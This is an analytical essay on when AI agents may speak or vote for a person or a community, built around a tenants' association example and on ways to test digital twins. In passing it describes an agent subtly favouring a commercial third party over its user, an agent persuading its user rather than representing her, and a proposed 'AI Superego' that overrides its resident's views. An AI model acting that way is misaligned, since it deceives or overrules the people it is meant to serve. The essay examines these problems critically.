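An agent could also change its position during the discussion, as its person might have done. Suppose an engineer tells the meeting that the renovation would cure the damp in Ana's bedroom. If her agent switches to voting in favour, it is predicting how she would respond to an argument she has never heard, which is harder than predicting her answer to a survey question. If it doesn't switch, her vote is fixed before the discussion, as in a postal ballot. The agent could instead take the engineer's argument back to Ana before the vote closes, but on Habermolt this would work only if she opened the email.

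## Who may authorise an agent to speak for a person or a community?

Predicting Ana's views accurately is neither necessary nor sufficient for having the right to speak for her. A pollster who has surveyed the building carefully may know exactly how she will vote, but he has no right to fill in her ballot, and the association would have to discard it even if he had ticked the box she was about to tick. Her cousin may have only a vague idea of her views, but he can vote for her if the association accepts proxies and she has signed the form.

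If a pollster guesses Ana's vote and casts it for her, she loses the chance to change her mind before voting closes and has no way to stop him from doing it again. This is true even if he guesses correctly, so that the tally is the same and she saves an evening. Even relatives who predict what an unconscious patient would have chosen get their right to decide from the law or the hospital's rules, not from their accuracy.

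### What Ana can do alone

Under the law of agency in common-law countries such as Britain and the United States, one person, the principal, agrees that another, the agent, will act on her behalf and under her control, and the agent agrees to do so. Ana needs nobody's permission to appoint an agent, and she can limit what it may do, inspect what it has done and dismiss it.

However, the association doesn't have to count the agent's vote just because Ana appointed it. If the charter allows only human proxies, or no proxies at all, her signature doesn't entitle the agent to vote. So even an agent that represents only one person depends on the community's rules when it acts inside the community.

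Limits protect Ana only if the other side knows about them. Suppose she tells her agent to accept no bill above 3,000 euros, but tells the builder that the agent handles everything for her. If the agent agrees to 4,000, a court may hold her to the deal, because her words led the builder to believe that the agent could make it. Lawyers call this apparent authority. Similarly, if Ana dismisses the agent, the builder may be entitled to rely on it until he learns of the dismissal.

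Ana can also approve an unauthorised action afterwards, which lawyers call ratification, but she has to know the important facts. Few of Habermolt's users ever revised an opinion their agents had submitted, so a developer shouldn't treat a lack of complaints as approval. A human agent's authority generally ends when the principal dies, but a program will keep voting until somebody switches it off.

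On the traditional view, an AI agent isn't an agent in the legal sense. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. A human agent owes the principal loyalty and care, and the principal can sue if the agent betrays her. A program can't owe Ana these duties, so a person or company has to take them on, and the terms she accepts when she signs up may exclude them.

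In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) distinguish a representative, who acts for one side as a lawyer should, from a go-between, who deals with both sides as a matchmaker does. Today's big online platforms are go-betweens that profit from both sides, and Kapoor and colleagues expect AI agents from the same companies to work the same way. If the company behind Ana's agent also takes a commission from builders, the agent might describe the renovation a little too favourably. Ana would have authorised the agent and could dismiss it, but she might never notice that she had a reason to.

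They instead propose "agent advocates" that users control and that act only in their users' interests. An advocate would run on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud, ideally using an open model that no platform can withdraw. It would carry credentials that list what it can do and identify an accountable person or company. Independent clearinghouses would check transactions between agents for fraud and collusion.

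This comes closest to the lawyer Ana would want. But Kapoor and colleagues accept that making an agent reliably loyal is "far from solved", and that a company that starts by serving users may later find it more profitable to serve itself. A credential could show who answers for the agent, but certifying that the agent had never favoured the builder would be much harder.

Ana could also give her agent less authority. *From Role to Person* (Andersson and Elmqvist, 2026) describes "twin agents" that stand in for an absent colleague by passing on her knowledge and views. A twin agent must never impersonate the colleague or commit her to anything. The paper is based on early design work at Aarhus University and has no results from real users yet.

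Andersson and Elmqvist are concerned with the person who receives the agent's answer. Suppose the builder asks Ana's agent whether she minds work on Saturdays, and it replies that she doesn't. If that surprises him, the agent's record of Ana may be wrong, he may not know her as well as he thought, or the model may have made the answer up. He can't tell which from the answer alone. Andersson and Elmqvist suggest that the agent should mark whether it is passing on something she wrote or inferring her view, and link to the source where there is one. There should also be an easy way for him to check with Ana.

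Banning the twin from making commitments makes its mistakes easier to correct. The builder may still schedule drilling for Saturdays because of what the twin told him, but Ana then has to undo a plan instead of a contract. Andersson and Elmqvist leave the represented person's consent for separate research, which is a large omission if an employer builds the twin.

### What a community needs first

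Ana can appoint an agent right away, but the association first needs a rule establishing what counts as an act of the association. That requires a defined membership, a procedure for making decisions and someone accountable.

The association's register lists 100 members, but the building also houses subtenants and teenagers, and the neighbours across the courtyard will hear the drilling. An agent for "the association" would represent a different group from an agent for "everyone affected by the work", and only the association has a list of people who could vote on appointing its agent. In *Democracy within, justice without*, the philosopher Wendy Salkin (2021) includes definite group membership among the features that separate formal from informal representation, along with a systematic method of authorisation, a systematic form of accountability and written norms. Without definite membership,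 it is hard to say who may take part in choosing or removing a representative.

If the charter lets a majority appoint a negotiator, 58 members can appoint an agent that Ana voted against, and a contract it signs may raise her bill. A stranger's personal agent couldn't do that to her, so the appointment procedure needs a firmer basis than the agent's usefulness. Voting alone can't provide that basis, because members would first have to agree on who votes and what majority is enough. In practice, the authority for those rules comes from a law, a founding agreement or long acceptance, none of which a software vendor can supply.

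Someone also has to answer for what the agent does, since fines and the threat of being voted out don't deter a program. The most detailed proposal comes from Civic AI, a project by Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, and Caroline Green of Oxford. RadicalxChange's *Civic AI Launches at Oxford* (2026) describes the project as an engineering blueprint for "kamis", a Japanese word for spirits that often belong to a place. Civic AI's website describes a kami as a "bounded local steward" that a neighbourhood, school or union governs, inspects, contests and can shut down.

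The project's rules on responsibility require every significant deployment to have a published Civic AI "Engagement Contract", ideally one page long. The contract sets out the agent's purpose and limits, names an accountable person, and lists who can pause the agent and what happens when it causes harm. Under the rules, anyone responsible for an agent must also have the budget and the power to stop it.

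For the tenants, such a contract might let the agent negotiate dates and noise but not the price. It could make the treasurer responsible, let any ten members pause the talks, and set money aside to compensate a member whom the agent wrongs. Ana could rely on these safeguards even after losing the vote on appointing the agent. In the project's own example, a city's flood-relief agent must pause if it suddenly rejects more than 25 per cent of claims in any district, so rejected claimants don't have to wait for the next election.

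The contract assumes that a community already exists to sign it. In its FAQ, Civic AI concedes that its preference for local decisions leaves open who decides what counts as "local" and who may refer a problem to a higher level. It also relies on the right to leave, since a community that dislikes a tool can copy it and rebuild elsewhere. This right protects a dissatisfied association better than a dissatisfied member, who may have to sell her flat to leave.

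According to the same answers, Taiwan's Alignment Assembly had democratic legitimacy because the 447 citizens who discussed online scams on behalf of 23 million people were a representative sample. George Gallup made a similar argument for polls. A good sample is a reason to take the assembly's advice seriously, but it took legislation to bind anyone who hadn't been there. Tang (2026) is more careful about the technology's role, saying in a speech that Civic AI "did not decide for those citizens".

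### Groups that can't appoint anyone

A city's renters have no register, charter or chairman. A council drafting a rule on damp may still want to hear from them, and a vendor may offer the council a "renters' agent". Nobody can authorise that agent to speak for the renters, but the council might still listen to it.

Saward (2006), in *The Representative Claim*, explains how the agent could come to represent renters anyway. He treats representation as something people claim, not only as a status that elections confer. A maker tells an audience that a subject stands for an object, which is a picture of some real group (the referent). Here the vendor is the maker, the agent is the subject, and the council is the audience. The referent is the city's actual renters, and the object might be "renters as people who fear higher rents".

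When a politician claims to speak for her district, she is usually both the person making the claim and the representative it describes, so her constituents know whom to argue with. When a company claims that its AI agent speaks for renters, the company makes the claim but the agent is the representative. Renters could correct the agent repeatedly without reaching the company that chose to portray them as worried about rent.

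Saward also says that the group may "read back" the claim by disputing how it is portrayed, or the claim may silence the group because the council feels that it has now heard from renters. He sets aside the question of which claims are justified, but in *What's going on in representation* he suggests asking what the people concerned think of a claim and whether they can make counter-claims. An AI agent could pass this test if the vendor published what the agent told the council and the council read renters' objections alongside it, but not if the conversation were confidential.

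Salkin gives the audience an even larger role. In the summary of her book *Speaking for Others*, she says that a person becomes an informal representative when an audience treats them as one, by inviting them to stand in for a group, relying on their account of it or attributing their words to it. This can happen without the person's intention or the group's permission. Her best example is Booker T. Washington, who in 1895 told an audience in Atlanta that the wisest Black Americans considered agitation for social equality foolish, and promised white Southerners his people's patient help. Nobody had elected him to speak for Black Americans, but the governor who introduced him, the crowd and later two presidents treated him as their spokesman, as did W. E. B. Du Bois, one of his fiercest critics.

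Salkin holds that the group's authorisation still makes a moral difference, because a representative without it has no power to make concessions. If the renters' agent says that most renters would accept a 2 per cent rise to pay for ventilation, the council may use this as a forecast and check it, but not treat the rise as something renters have agreed to.

An agent that serves one person can also end up in this role. Salkin (2021) points out in *The Conscription of Informal Political Representatives* that people often become representatives without wanting to or even knowing it. If the builder asks Ana's agent how "the owners" feel and then bases his plans on the reply, he has made it a spokesman for 44 people who never appointed it. The agent should refer him to the association.

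A typical villager can speak as a member of her community, and what she says is useful evidence, but she speaks for the community only if her words commit it, as a company spokesman's promise commits the company. *Representation and Epistemic Violence* (Townsend and Lupin, 2021) describes real cases in which organisers confused the two. In Nigeria, the organisers of a UN-backed forest programme had to consult local communities. They invited a few villagers they considered typical and treated their participation as that of the communities. In Uganda, organisations divided the population into groups such as bricklayers and charcoal dealers, then picked "representatives" who had no mandate from those groups. People could easily make the same mistake with a model trained to give a typical renter's answers, and consulting it costs much less than visiting a village.

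Salkin proposes that audiences treat someone as speaking for a group only if it is reasonable to think that she knows enough, she is willing, the group has authorised her or would do so, and any presumption against treating her this way has been overcome. An AI agent's knowledge can be checked against surveys. Willingness has no obvious meaning for a program, although its developer could accept a representative's duties. The weak point is "would do so", because a vendor could use the model itself to predict whether renters would authorise it. That would repeat the pollster's mistake of treating a prediction as permission.

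Some feminist thinkers consider it arrogant to speak for others, even when women speak for other women. Alcoff (1991), in *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, asks whether it is ever valid, especially when the speaker is more privileged than the people spoken for. She doesn't conclude that everyone should speak only for themselves, which would leave many people unheard. She wants speakers to examine why they want to speak, how their position affects what their words mean, whether they will take responsibility for what they say, and what effects it is likely to have. A developer can ask these questions before releasing an AI agent that speaks for renters. The agent can also produce fluent answers, but it has no reputation or position to lose if they are false.

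Salkin's requirements for people who represent oppressed groups are more practical. They should consult the group, be open with it, welcome its criticism and tolerate dissent. These duties normally take priority over doing what would best advance the group's cause. An AI agent could be unusually good at consultation, because it can interview thousands of renters in their own languages and record who disagreed. It is harder to hold to account than a human spokesman, who can lose his standing through protests and public disavowals. If the council is the customer, the agent's vendor may lose nothing when renters complain.

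### Does the representative need to have lived it?

An AI agent has no experience of renting a flat or wheezing because of damp. Jane Mansbridge's 1999 article "Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?" helps show when this lack of shared experience matters. She answers yes, under certain conditions. Shared experience is most valuable when a group mistrusts outsiders, or when its interests on a new issue haven't yet taken a clear form. It also matters where people have long doubted the group's fitness to govern, or where past discrimination has damaged trust in the institution.

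A developer could reply that a language model has read more accounts of damp flats than any renter has, and can quote them. That may be enough for familiar questions. On a new one, such as whether sensors should report the humidity in each tenant's flat to the landlord, there may be little to quote, but a renter can see what is at stake from her own life. Giving the seat to an AI agent instead of a renter also does nothing to show that renters can govern.

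But Salkin notes that requiring a spokesperson to belong to the group puts the work on people who may already have too much to cope with, and excuses everyone else. She gives five situations in which an outsider may be better: members can't get into the meeting, the task would burden them too heavily, the audience would discount what they say, they ask for an outsider, or speaking would expose them to serious harm. An AI agent seems most useful in the last case. A renter with an insecure lease could have it report damp in her home without giving her name, though someone the council trusts would need to confirm that she exists.

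Salkin adds a presumption that outsiders should defer to a group if its oppressors once justified their rule by saying its members couldn't govern themselves. An outsider can overcome this presumption only with the group's authorisation and in active conversation with its members. An AI agent is an outsider to every human group, so the presumption applies to it whenever such a group is involved.

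On balance, an agent that nobody authorised can reasonably bring evidence about a group to people who would otherwise ignore that evidence, as long as members can see what the agent reports and respond. But it shouldn't bargain for them. A council that wants renters to accept a compromise would have to help them form a body that could accept one on their behalf.

### When Ana and the association want different things

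The tenants' association has a procedure, but its members can still disagree. Suppose the motion needs 59 votes and has 58, so Ana's vote decides it. She has seen the correct quote and still opposes the motion. Then her agent reads an engineer's report that the old boiler will probably fail this winter, leaving 70 members without heating. Ana's flat has its own heater. The association is also negotiating compensation for members whose homes the work would disrupt. Ana has told her agent in confidence that she would vote in favour for 500 euros.

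| | The engineer's report | The vote | The 500 euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal agent (a delegate) | Tells Ana | Against, unless she changes her mind or gets her price | Keeps the figure secret and asks for more |
| Trustee for Ana | Considers what it means for her, including angry neighbours | Whichever way serves her better | Keeps the figure secret, but may settle early |
| Community agent | Tells every member | Argues for the work if the association has told it to, but can't cast her vote | Would offer no more, if it knew |

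Even a loyal agent shouldn't lie to the neighbours, and if the boiler were leaking carbon monoxide, the agent shouldn't keep quiet to protect Ana's bargaining position. American lawyers may generally break a client's confidence to prevent death or serious injury. The case is harder when the harm to other people is a cold winter, because a human owner in Ana's position could lawfully vote against the work.

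The compensation shows why one agent can't fully serve both sides. Suppose the association would pay Ana up to 2,000 euros for her agreement, and her minimum is 500. If they settle on x euros, she gains x − 500 and the association saves 2,000 − x. The two amounts add up to 1,500, so every extra euro for Ana costs the association a euro. However well it reasoned, an agent with a duty to get the best deal for each would have to aim for 2,000 and 500 at once. It would also have to keep Ana's minimum secret from the association while telling the association everything useful it knew.

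The proposals for AI agents deal with this conflict very differently.

| | Source of authority | Whom the agent serves | Can it commit anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin agents | Not settled | The absent person, by informing her colleagues | No |
| Agent advocates | The user | The user alone | Yes, the user |
| Civic AI's Kamis | The community, through a published contract | One community | Within the contract |
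| Bit-politeia's agents | The resident, who has to appoint one | Science, then the community, then the resident | Yes, by voting |

The last of these comes from *Bit-politeia* (Yang, 2026), which proposes an online community of researchers whose agents would judge scientific work and reward it with a virtual currency. Nobody appears to have built it. Every member, or "resident", must authorise an agent, which Yang calls the resident's "AI Superego", and can take part only through it. The agent puts the progress of science first, the good of the community second and the resident's legitimate interests third. It may disregard opinions that conflict with these aims or that it finds unreasonable.

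An agent with these priorities would probably vote for the renovation despite Ana's objection, although Yang's rules would still forbid it to reveal her private information. One argument for this order of priority is that it is public, so residents know before they join that the agent may overrule them. Another is that it suits peer review, where scientists are supposed to judge papers fairly and not help their friends. But voters have no such duty, and it seems wrong to call the agent Ana's representative if it puts her last and she has no other way to be heard.

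Kapoor and colleagues' advocates have the opposite problem. They never sacrifice the user to the group, but the researchers admit that these advocates don't solve collective-action problems, in which each side does what is best for itself and everyone ends up worse off. If all 42 opponents sent advocates to demand 2,000 euros each, the renovation might become too expensive, and the boiler would fail anyway.

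The cleanest solution is to use separate agents. Ana's would handle her vote and her compensation, the association's would negotiate for the association, and the two would deal with each other openly as opponents. This works only if they don't share a memory. If two agents from one company store what they learn in the same place, they are, for Ana's purposes, a single agent working for both sides.

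If the association can afford only one agent, Ana and the association need to agree on its priorities before either knows who will benefit. They could decide that the agent must never reveal a member's confidences, must cast each vote as the member instructs, and must otherwise work for the association. They might also have it split any gain from a bargain equally, which would give Ana 1,250 euros. A rule that always put the association first would be just as clear, but Ana would then be unwise to tell the agent about the 500 euros.

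Without such an agreement, the agent should tell both sides about the conflict and stop acting in the matter, as a lawyer normally has to when two clients want opposite things. Ana would then have to fill in the ballot herself.

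## What evidence would justify relying on such an agent?

Even if the charter allows AI proxies and Ana has signed the form, she needs a reason to expect her agent to vote as she would want. A vendor can offer evidence ranging from survey scores to real-world results, but each kind would miss an important failure.

| Evidence | What it can show | A failure it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting her survey answers | The agent knows her opinions on the survey's topics | She says one thing in a survey and does another when it costs her money |
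| Predicting real decisions hidden from the agent | It would have voted as she did on similar motions | It got those votes right for the wrong reasons and will fail on a new kind of motion |
| Her own review of what it said | She accepts its words and reasons | It talked her into them |
| Judgement by people who know her | It comes across as her | She holds a view that she has never told them |
| Effects on real outcomes | She got what she wanted | It voted wrongly, but the motion would have passed anyway |

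The table runs from the evidence furthest from the agent's actual job to the closest. The same order works for a community agent, with polls of the members replacing Ana's survey answers and past ballots replacing her votes. The evidence higher in the table is still needed, because a survey can test an agent on hundreds of questions, while Ana may see the outcome of only one renovation in ten years.

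Most of the published evidence comes from surveys, and some of it is weak. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) lists how researchers have validated their simulations. Some compared the distribution of simulated answers with that of a real survey. Others relied partly on less rigorous checks, such as whether simulated shoppers bought less when prices rose, or whether written explanations looked plausible. Language models are good at producing plausible text, so plausibility is weak evidence. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) describes the problem as a gap between "survey-shaped output and valid evidence". Even a proper comparison validates a simulation only on what was compared, which is why *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) asks researchers to say whether they tested a twin on the pattern of one person's answers or on the differences between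 people.

Asking an agent to predict decisions that were hidden from it is a closer test of its job than asking it to predict survey answers. *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (2026) tests whether AI twins can judge a stranger as their person would, using the real first conversations of 355 pairs of people, which the researchers kept from the model. For Ana, the equivalent is to hide her votes on the roof and the boiler, along with any minutes that reveal them, and ask the agent how she voted. Unlike survey answers, those votes cost her money. However, if she has opposed every expense so far, an agent that always votes against would get a perfect score, then wrongly oppose the first motion that saved money.

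Ana's review can catch bad reasons as well as bad votes if she reads what the agent has said. Outcomes matter most to her, but they are the hardest to interpret. If the agent gets her 1,250 euros in compensation, nobody knows what she would have got by herself. The association could let a random half of the willing members use agents and compare the two halves, but that would measure the average effect of using an agent, not the effect of using Ana's.

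### What friends can tell

When someone has died or is too ill to review what their agent says, friends and relatives may be the only people who can. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (*Individual Turing Test*, 2026) gave a small language model about ten years of one volunteer's private messages. They then asked judges to rank the volunteer's real answers and several imitations by how likely the volunteer was to have written them. Seven judges who had been the volunteer's friends for at least three years ranked the real answers first more often than any imitation. Five strangers, who had read only a short profile of the volunteer, ranked one of the imitations above the real answers. An agent that convinces its builder may therefore not convince someone who knows the person well, such as Ana's sister.

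Fine-tuning the model on the messages helped it write like the volunteer, but looking up old messages helped more with questions about opinions and preferences. A judge who responds mainly to style could therefore prefer the agent that represents someone's views less accurately.

People do seem to rely on style when judging who they are talking to. In *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), groups of three friends played a game over text chat. One friend had up to ten minutes to work out which of the other two was imitating the other, while all three discussed a problem such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper. The guessers were right in 17 of 30 rounds, little better than chance. They relied mostly on word choice, spelling and signs of traits such as sociability, and rarely on values or preferences. Those who guessed wrong were 72 per cent sure on average.

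The researchers then built an AI impersonator of the paper's lead author from an archive of about 434,000 messages, a personality test and a short autobiography. His friends and colleagues picked him over the AI in 13 of 20 rounds. When the AI competed with a friend imitating him, they picked the AI in 7 of 10. Neither result differs reliably from chance. With only 20 rounds, 13 correct guesses are compatible with a true success rate of about 43 to 82 per cent. At most, the study suggests that a machine may imitate someone about as well as his friends can, and that passing such a test is little evidence of how it would vote on his behalf.

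### Is being indistinguishable the right standard?

The Collective Intelligence Project proposes a "Volitional Turing Test," which an agent passes if the person it represents can't distinguish its decisions from those she would have made. It wants to combine this test with a measure of how accurately the agent represents her values and a continuing search for gaps in what the agent knows about her. The project doesn't describe how to run the test.

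The simplest procedure is to show Ana the agent's vote and reasons and ask whether they are hers. But she may say yes because the reasons have persuaded her, or because the agent puts her case better than she can, as some people in Fell's energy study felt. A persuasive agent could therefore pass this version of the test without having predicted her vote or her reasons.

Ana could instead decide first, without seeing the agent's answer. This would keep the answer from persuading her, but it would turn the test into an ordinary comparison with hidden decisions. To keep the original idea, a developer could wait a few weeks, then show her a mixture of her own decisions and the agent's, without labels or reasons, and ask which are hers. Her own decisions would serve as a control, since she might well disown some of them. People change about a fifth of their survey answers within two weeks.

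Even a well-run version of the test would favor the wrong agent in some cases. An agent that repeated Ana's mistake about the cost of the renovation would pass as indistinguishable from her. An agent that noticed the correct quote and told her about it would fail, although she would probably thank it. The test is therefore suitable for evaluating delegates, but it would give good trustees low scores.

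Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, offers a way to measure indistinguishability and a programme for studying it. Resembling a particular person is separate from seeming human, which is what most Turing tests measure, and from being an individual with something at stake. If judges have to pick the real person from a pair and are right in a share *a* of the rounds, the agent's score is

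$$I=1-|2a-1|$$

An agent scores 1 if the judges are right half the time and 0 if they are always right. It also scores 0 if they are always wrong, because such judges can evidently tell the two apart. The 13 correct guesses out of 20 give a score of 0.70, though the true score could be between about 0.36 and 1. A score applies only to the kind of judge and procedure used, as the difference between friends and strangers in Guo and colleagues' study shows.

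Brunet proposes four experiments, none of which has results yet. One would remove parts of a clone, such as its memory, and measure how long judges take to notice, over periods from ten minutes to six months. Another would show the same clones to strangers, colleagues and close relations, and ask how they recognized them as clones. The clue might be a change in values, or the lack of the grudges and weariness that a real person accumulates. A third would vary whether the clone believes that its operator can undo the consequences of its actions, since a clone that believes this may be less cautious than the person it copies. The last would measure how long and broad a task a deliberately limited clone can handle before its limits show. As far as Brunet knows, nobody has tested whether people can detect a clone over weeks or months.

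The programme compares the clone's answers with how much the person's own answers vary over the same period, because she wouldn't have answered identically six months later either. Over long periods, Brunet thinks a clone should match someone's "climate", or how likely they are to respond in each way given their history and the situation, rather than their exact behaviour. That standard is sensible for a likeness but odd for a proxy, because an agent voting for an undecided tenant would match her more often by always choosing the side she leans towards than by reproducing her doubts. Asking her would be better than either.

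Ana needs the agent to reach the right decision and to recognise when it might not. If it openly identifies itself as an agent, it doesn't have to pass for her.

### How long a test has to be

If an agent agrees with Ana on a share *p* of *n* hidden questions, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

When measured agreement is 80 per cent, the margin of error is about 11 points with 50 questions and about 5.5 with 200. A vendor who reports 80 per cent from a 50-question test therefore can't rule out a true figure of 70, which an agent might reach just by answering like a typical owner.

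The vendor should also put the same questions to a demographic persona running on the same model and compare its answers with the agent's, question by question. Here is an invented result for 50 yes-or-no questions.

| | Persona right | Persona wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin right | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Twin wrong | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Total | 33 | 17 | 50 |

The twin scored 80 per cent and the persona 66 on the same 50 questions. They gave the same answer on 41, so only the other nine help show which is better. The twin was right on eight of those nine. If neither were better, a split at least that uneven would occur in only about 4 per cent of tests. If the two had taken separate tests of 50 questions each, the 14-point lead would have a margin of error of about 17 points and could easily be luck.

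Comparing two agents question by question helps most when they seldom differ, but Park and colleagues' best agents differed from the demographic prediction on nearly a third of answers. Suppose Ana's twin and the persona disagreed on 17 of the 50 questions, and the twin did better on 12 of them and the persona on 5. The twin's lead would be the same seven questions, but chance alone would produce a split that uneven about one time in seven. With 200 questions in the same proportions, chance would produce a split that uneven about one time in a thousand.

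These calculations assume that the questions are independent and resemble the motions the agent will face. Fifty questions about noise provide much less evidence than 50 independent ones. Answering 200 questions is a lot of work, so it makes sense for Ana only if the agent will cast many votes for her.

### What an average score can hide

The agents that follow the majority among owners or renters are right for 69 of the 100 members, but for only 33 of the 55 renters. A vendor should therefore report the error for the worst-served group as well as the average. The groups have to be fixed in advance, because any agent would score zero on a group made up of the people it gets wrong. They can include members with unusual records, such as those who usually vote with the minority. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) makes a similar check in personality prediction by looking separately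 at people with low or high scores on a trait. Many of the models' predictions stayed close to what is typical of people in general, so their low average error did not show that they had learned anything about individuals. Results for small groups are less certain. With nine people, an accuracy of 80 per cent has a margin of error of about 26 points.

According to the Collective Intelligence Project, an agent also needs some way to decide when to act alone and when to go back to its person, especially if the decision is ambiguous or the stakes are high. This works only if the agent's confidence is calibrated, meaning that it is right on about 95 per cent of the votes for which it claims 95 per cent confidence. An agent that is right on 80 of 100 motions might be 95 per cent accurate on 60 of them and little better than a coin toss on the other 40. If its confidence reflects this difference,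 it can vote on the 60 and refer the rest to Ana, making about three mistakes instead of 20.

Where to set the threshold depends on what a mistake costs. If the agent is right with probability *p*, a wrong vote costs Ana *L*, and being asked costs her *c* in time and trouble, the agent should ask whenever

$$(1-p)\,L>c$$

If a wrong vote would cost her 100 euros and she puts the cost of an interruption at 5 euros, the agent should ask her whenever it is less than 95 per cent confident. For a vote that could cost her 3,000 euros, it should ask unless it is more than 99.8 per cent confident, which in practice means it should always ask.

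A test result also goes out of date. As Guo and colleagues gave their model more of the volunteer's history, its answers came closer to the real ones until it had about eight years of messages. Beyond that, they got slightly worse, perhaps because the volunteer had changed since the oldest messages. Ana's developer should retest her agent from time to time, and ask Ana some of the old questions again to see whether the agent has got worse or she has changed her mind. The model can change too. Wellyanto and colleagues can't rerun their system, partly because its supplier has retired the model. If a supplier replaces the model behind Ana's agent, the old score no longer applies.

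Finally, the test questions must be new to the model. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (Gao, Han and Liang, 2026) emphasises tests on data from after a model's training cutoff, using open models whose cutoff dates are public. A local ballot is less likely than a famous survey to be in the training data, but its result may be in the emails the agent can search.

### How many people is a simulation worth?

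The distance between a model's answers and the real distribution is hard for a tenants' association to use. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) converts a model's error into a number of human survey respondents.

Their method needs past questions with known human answers. For each question, the model simulates *k* respondents, and the researchers calculate a range for the true average as if those respondents were real. In the simplest version, the range is

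$$\bar y_k\ \pm\ z\,s_k\sqrt{\frac{C}{k}}$$

Here ȳₖ is the average simulated answer, sₖ measures how much the answers vary, *z* is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, and *C* is a factor above 1 that widens the range to allow for the model's bias. Increasing *k*, the number of simulated answers, narrows the range around the model's average answer rather than the public's, so a large enough *k* will exclude the true figure. In one illustration, the real share is 40 per cent and the model's is 60 per cent. With six simulated answers or fewer, the range is too wide to be useful, and with 18 or more it misses the real share.

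The researchers increase *k* until the ranges miss the human results on too many of the past questions. Then they divide the largest acceptable *k* by *C* to get the number of real people the model is worth. For 95 per cent confidence, they allow misses on only 2.5 per cent of the questions, because the human results are uncertain too. The number therefore depends heavily on the questions the model handles worst, and the model may be worth more on a typical question.

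On American opinion questions, GPT-4o's answers were as informative as those of about 58 people, the highest figure among the eight models tested. For predicting whether schoolchildren would answer maths questions correctly, the figure was about 20 or fewer for every model. Newer models may do better.

A random sample of 58 people from a large population has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points on an evenly divided yes-or-no question. In a building with 100 members, the association could get the same margin by asking 37 of them at random, because each answer covers a larger share of the membership. A model that is as accurate as a sample of 58 Americans on national questions may also be only as accurate as a much smaller sample of tenants on a question about their own boiler.

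Gao and colleagues use a similar name, "equivalent sample size", for a different measure, the number of people's records a conventional statistical model would need to predict individuals as well as a language model does. That number was about 20 for hourly wages and about 600 for home ownership. Both measures vary so much by subject that a single figure for a model would mean little.

A model can also be combined with a poll. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) treats a model's answers as extra information whose quality varies by question, and looks for the best way to divide a fixed number of human respondents between questions. If a model predicts well who would pay more for an oat-milk latte but badly who would ban gas stoves, more of the respondents should be asked about stoves. The association could likewise let an agent estimate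 views on paint colours and ask the members themselves about the price.

### Before a council relies on it

A council setting a rule for all the city's renters can do more harm with a bad simulation than a tenants' association can, and the renters can't dismiss the agent. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) starts from two worries. A simulation of how people would respond to a policy is hard to validate, because nobody can observe the effects of policies that a government didn't choose. An accurate simulation can also be dangerous. The same model of immigrants' behaviour could help a government design better services or plan more effective deportations. In the tenants' case, a builder could use an accurate model of the association to find the highest price its members would accept.

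Policymakers shouldn't treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical findings. Suppose renters have learned not to report damp because landlords evict those who complain. A model trained on complaint records would predict few complaints, and a test against later records would confirm the prediction. Luo and colleagues therefore propose three preconditions: developers should check such a model against what the community itself reports, gather data with its participation and disclose what variety the model can't capture. If they can't do this, they should leave the group out and say so prominently in the policy record.

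The next precondition is participation. The people concerned should help choose the scenarios and outcomes before anyone builds the model, and should be able to contest the results before they influence a recommendation. The last precondition is accountability, which requires a public record of who commissioned the simulation, who chose its scenarios and who validated it. Whoever commissions the simulation shouldn't control its validation, and the people it affects need a formal way to challenge it. Developers should also publish and update reports on how they built the simulation and what happened when others used it.

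The case for independent validation and a right to challenge is strong because the people harmed by an error rarely chose the model. The participation rule is harder to apply. Luo and colleagues would count any difference between a model's output and the community's reports as a failure of the model, but renters may disagree with each other, and those who attend a workshop may not be typical. Leaving a group out of the simulation also protects it only if the council then asks its members directly. A council that has to recruit renters to design, test and interpret a simulation may find that it could have asked them about the policy for the same money.

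### When a lighter test is enough

Demanding all this evidence for every use would be excessive. If Ana's agent drafts a message to the builder and she reads it before sending it, correcting a mistake takes her a minute. A mistake also does little harm when an agent helps the committee guess which questions members will ask at a meeting. The test should become stricter as mistakes become more harmful, harder to notice and harder to undo.

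*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) makes a similar distinction after comparing 37 language models as survey respondents. It accepts using them to guess the direction of an effect before a pilot study, but not to replace a human sample. The best model scored 0.81 on its overall measure, compared with 0.82 for a statistical model fitted to other people's answers and 0.89 for real answers from the same people. In *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025), emergency planners knew that a simulation couldn't include everything but still found it useful for improving their procedures. Their goal of protecting life was already settled, so they didn't need the simulation to find out what anyone wanted.

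A result produced for a low-stakes purpose can end up being used for a higher-stakes one without anyone deciding that it should. Luo and colleagues warn that once a provisional result enters the policy record, later decision-makers may treat it as established. For example, a rough guess that "most renters would accept a small increase" might begin as a note for a meeting and end up in the budget. A lightly tested result should therefore be labeled with its intended use, and anyone who wants to use it for something else should test it again.

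For a binding vote or a contract, the conditions are stricter.

| Condition | Agent for Ana | Agent for the association |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Her signature, and a charter that accepts it | A decision under the charter, and a named person who answers for the agent |
| A defined task | To follow her stated view, her informed view or her interests | To report members' views or to carry out their decision |
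| Evidence from the same kind of decision | Her own past votes, hidden from the agent | Past ballots and polls of the members, hidden from the agent |
| A baseline to beat | A typical owner, compared question by question | The last poll, or a small random sample of members |
| Accuracy where it is hardest | Motions on which she differs from other owners | The worst-served group, with groups fixed in advance |
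| Abstention | Asks her when its calibrated confidence is too low for the stakes | Calls for a poll or a vote |
| Review | She can see and correct its position before it counts | Members can see its report and challenge it |
| New questions | None that she answered in its interview or its stored messages | None with results in its training data or files |
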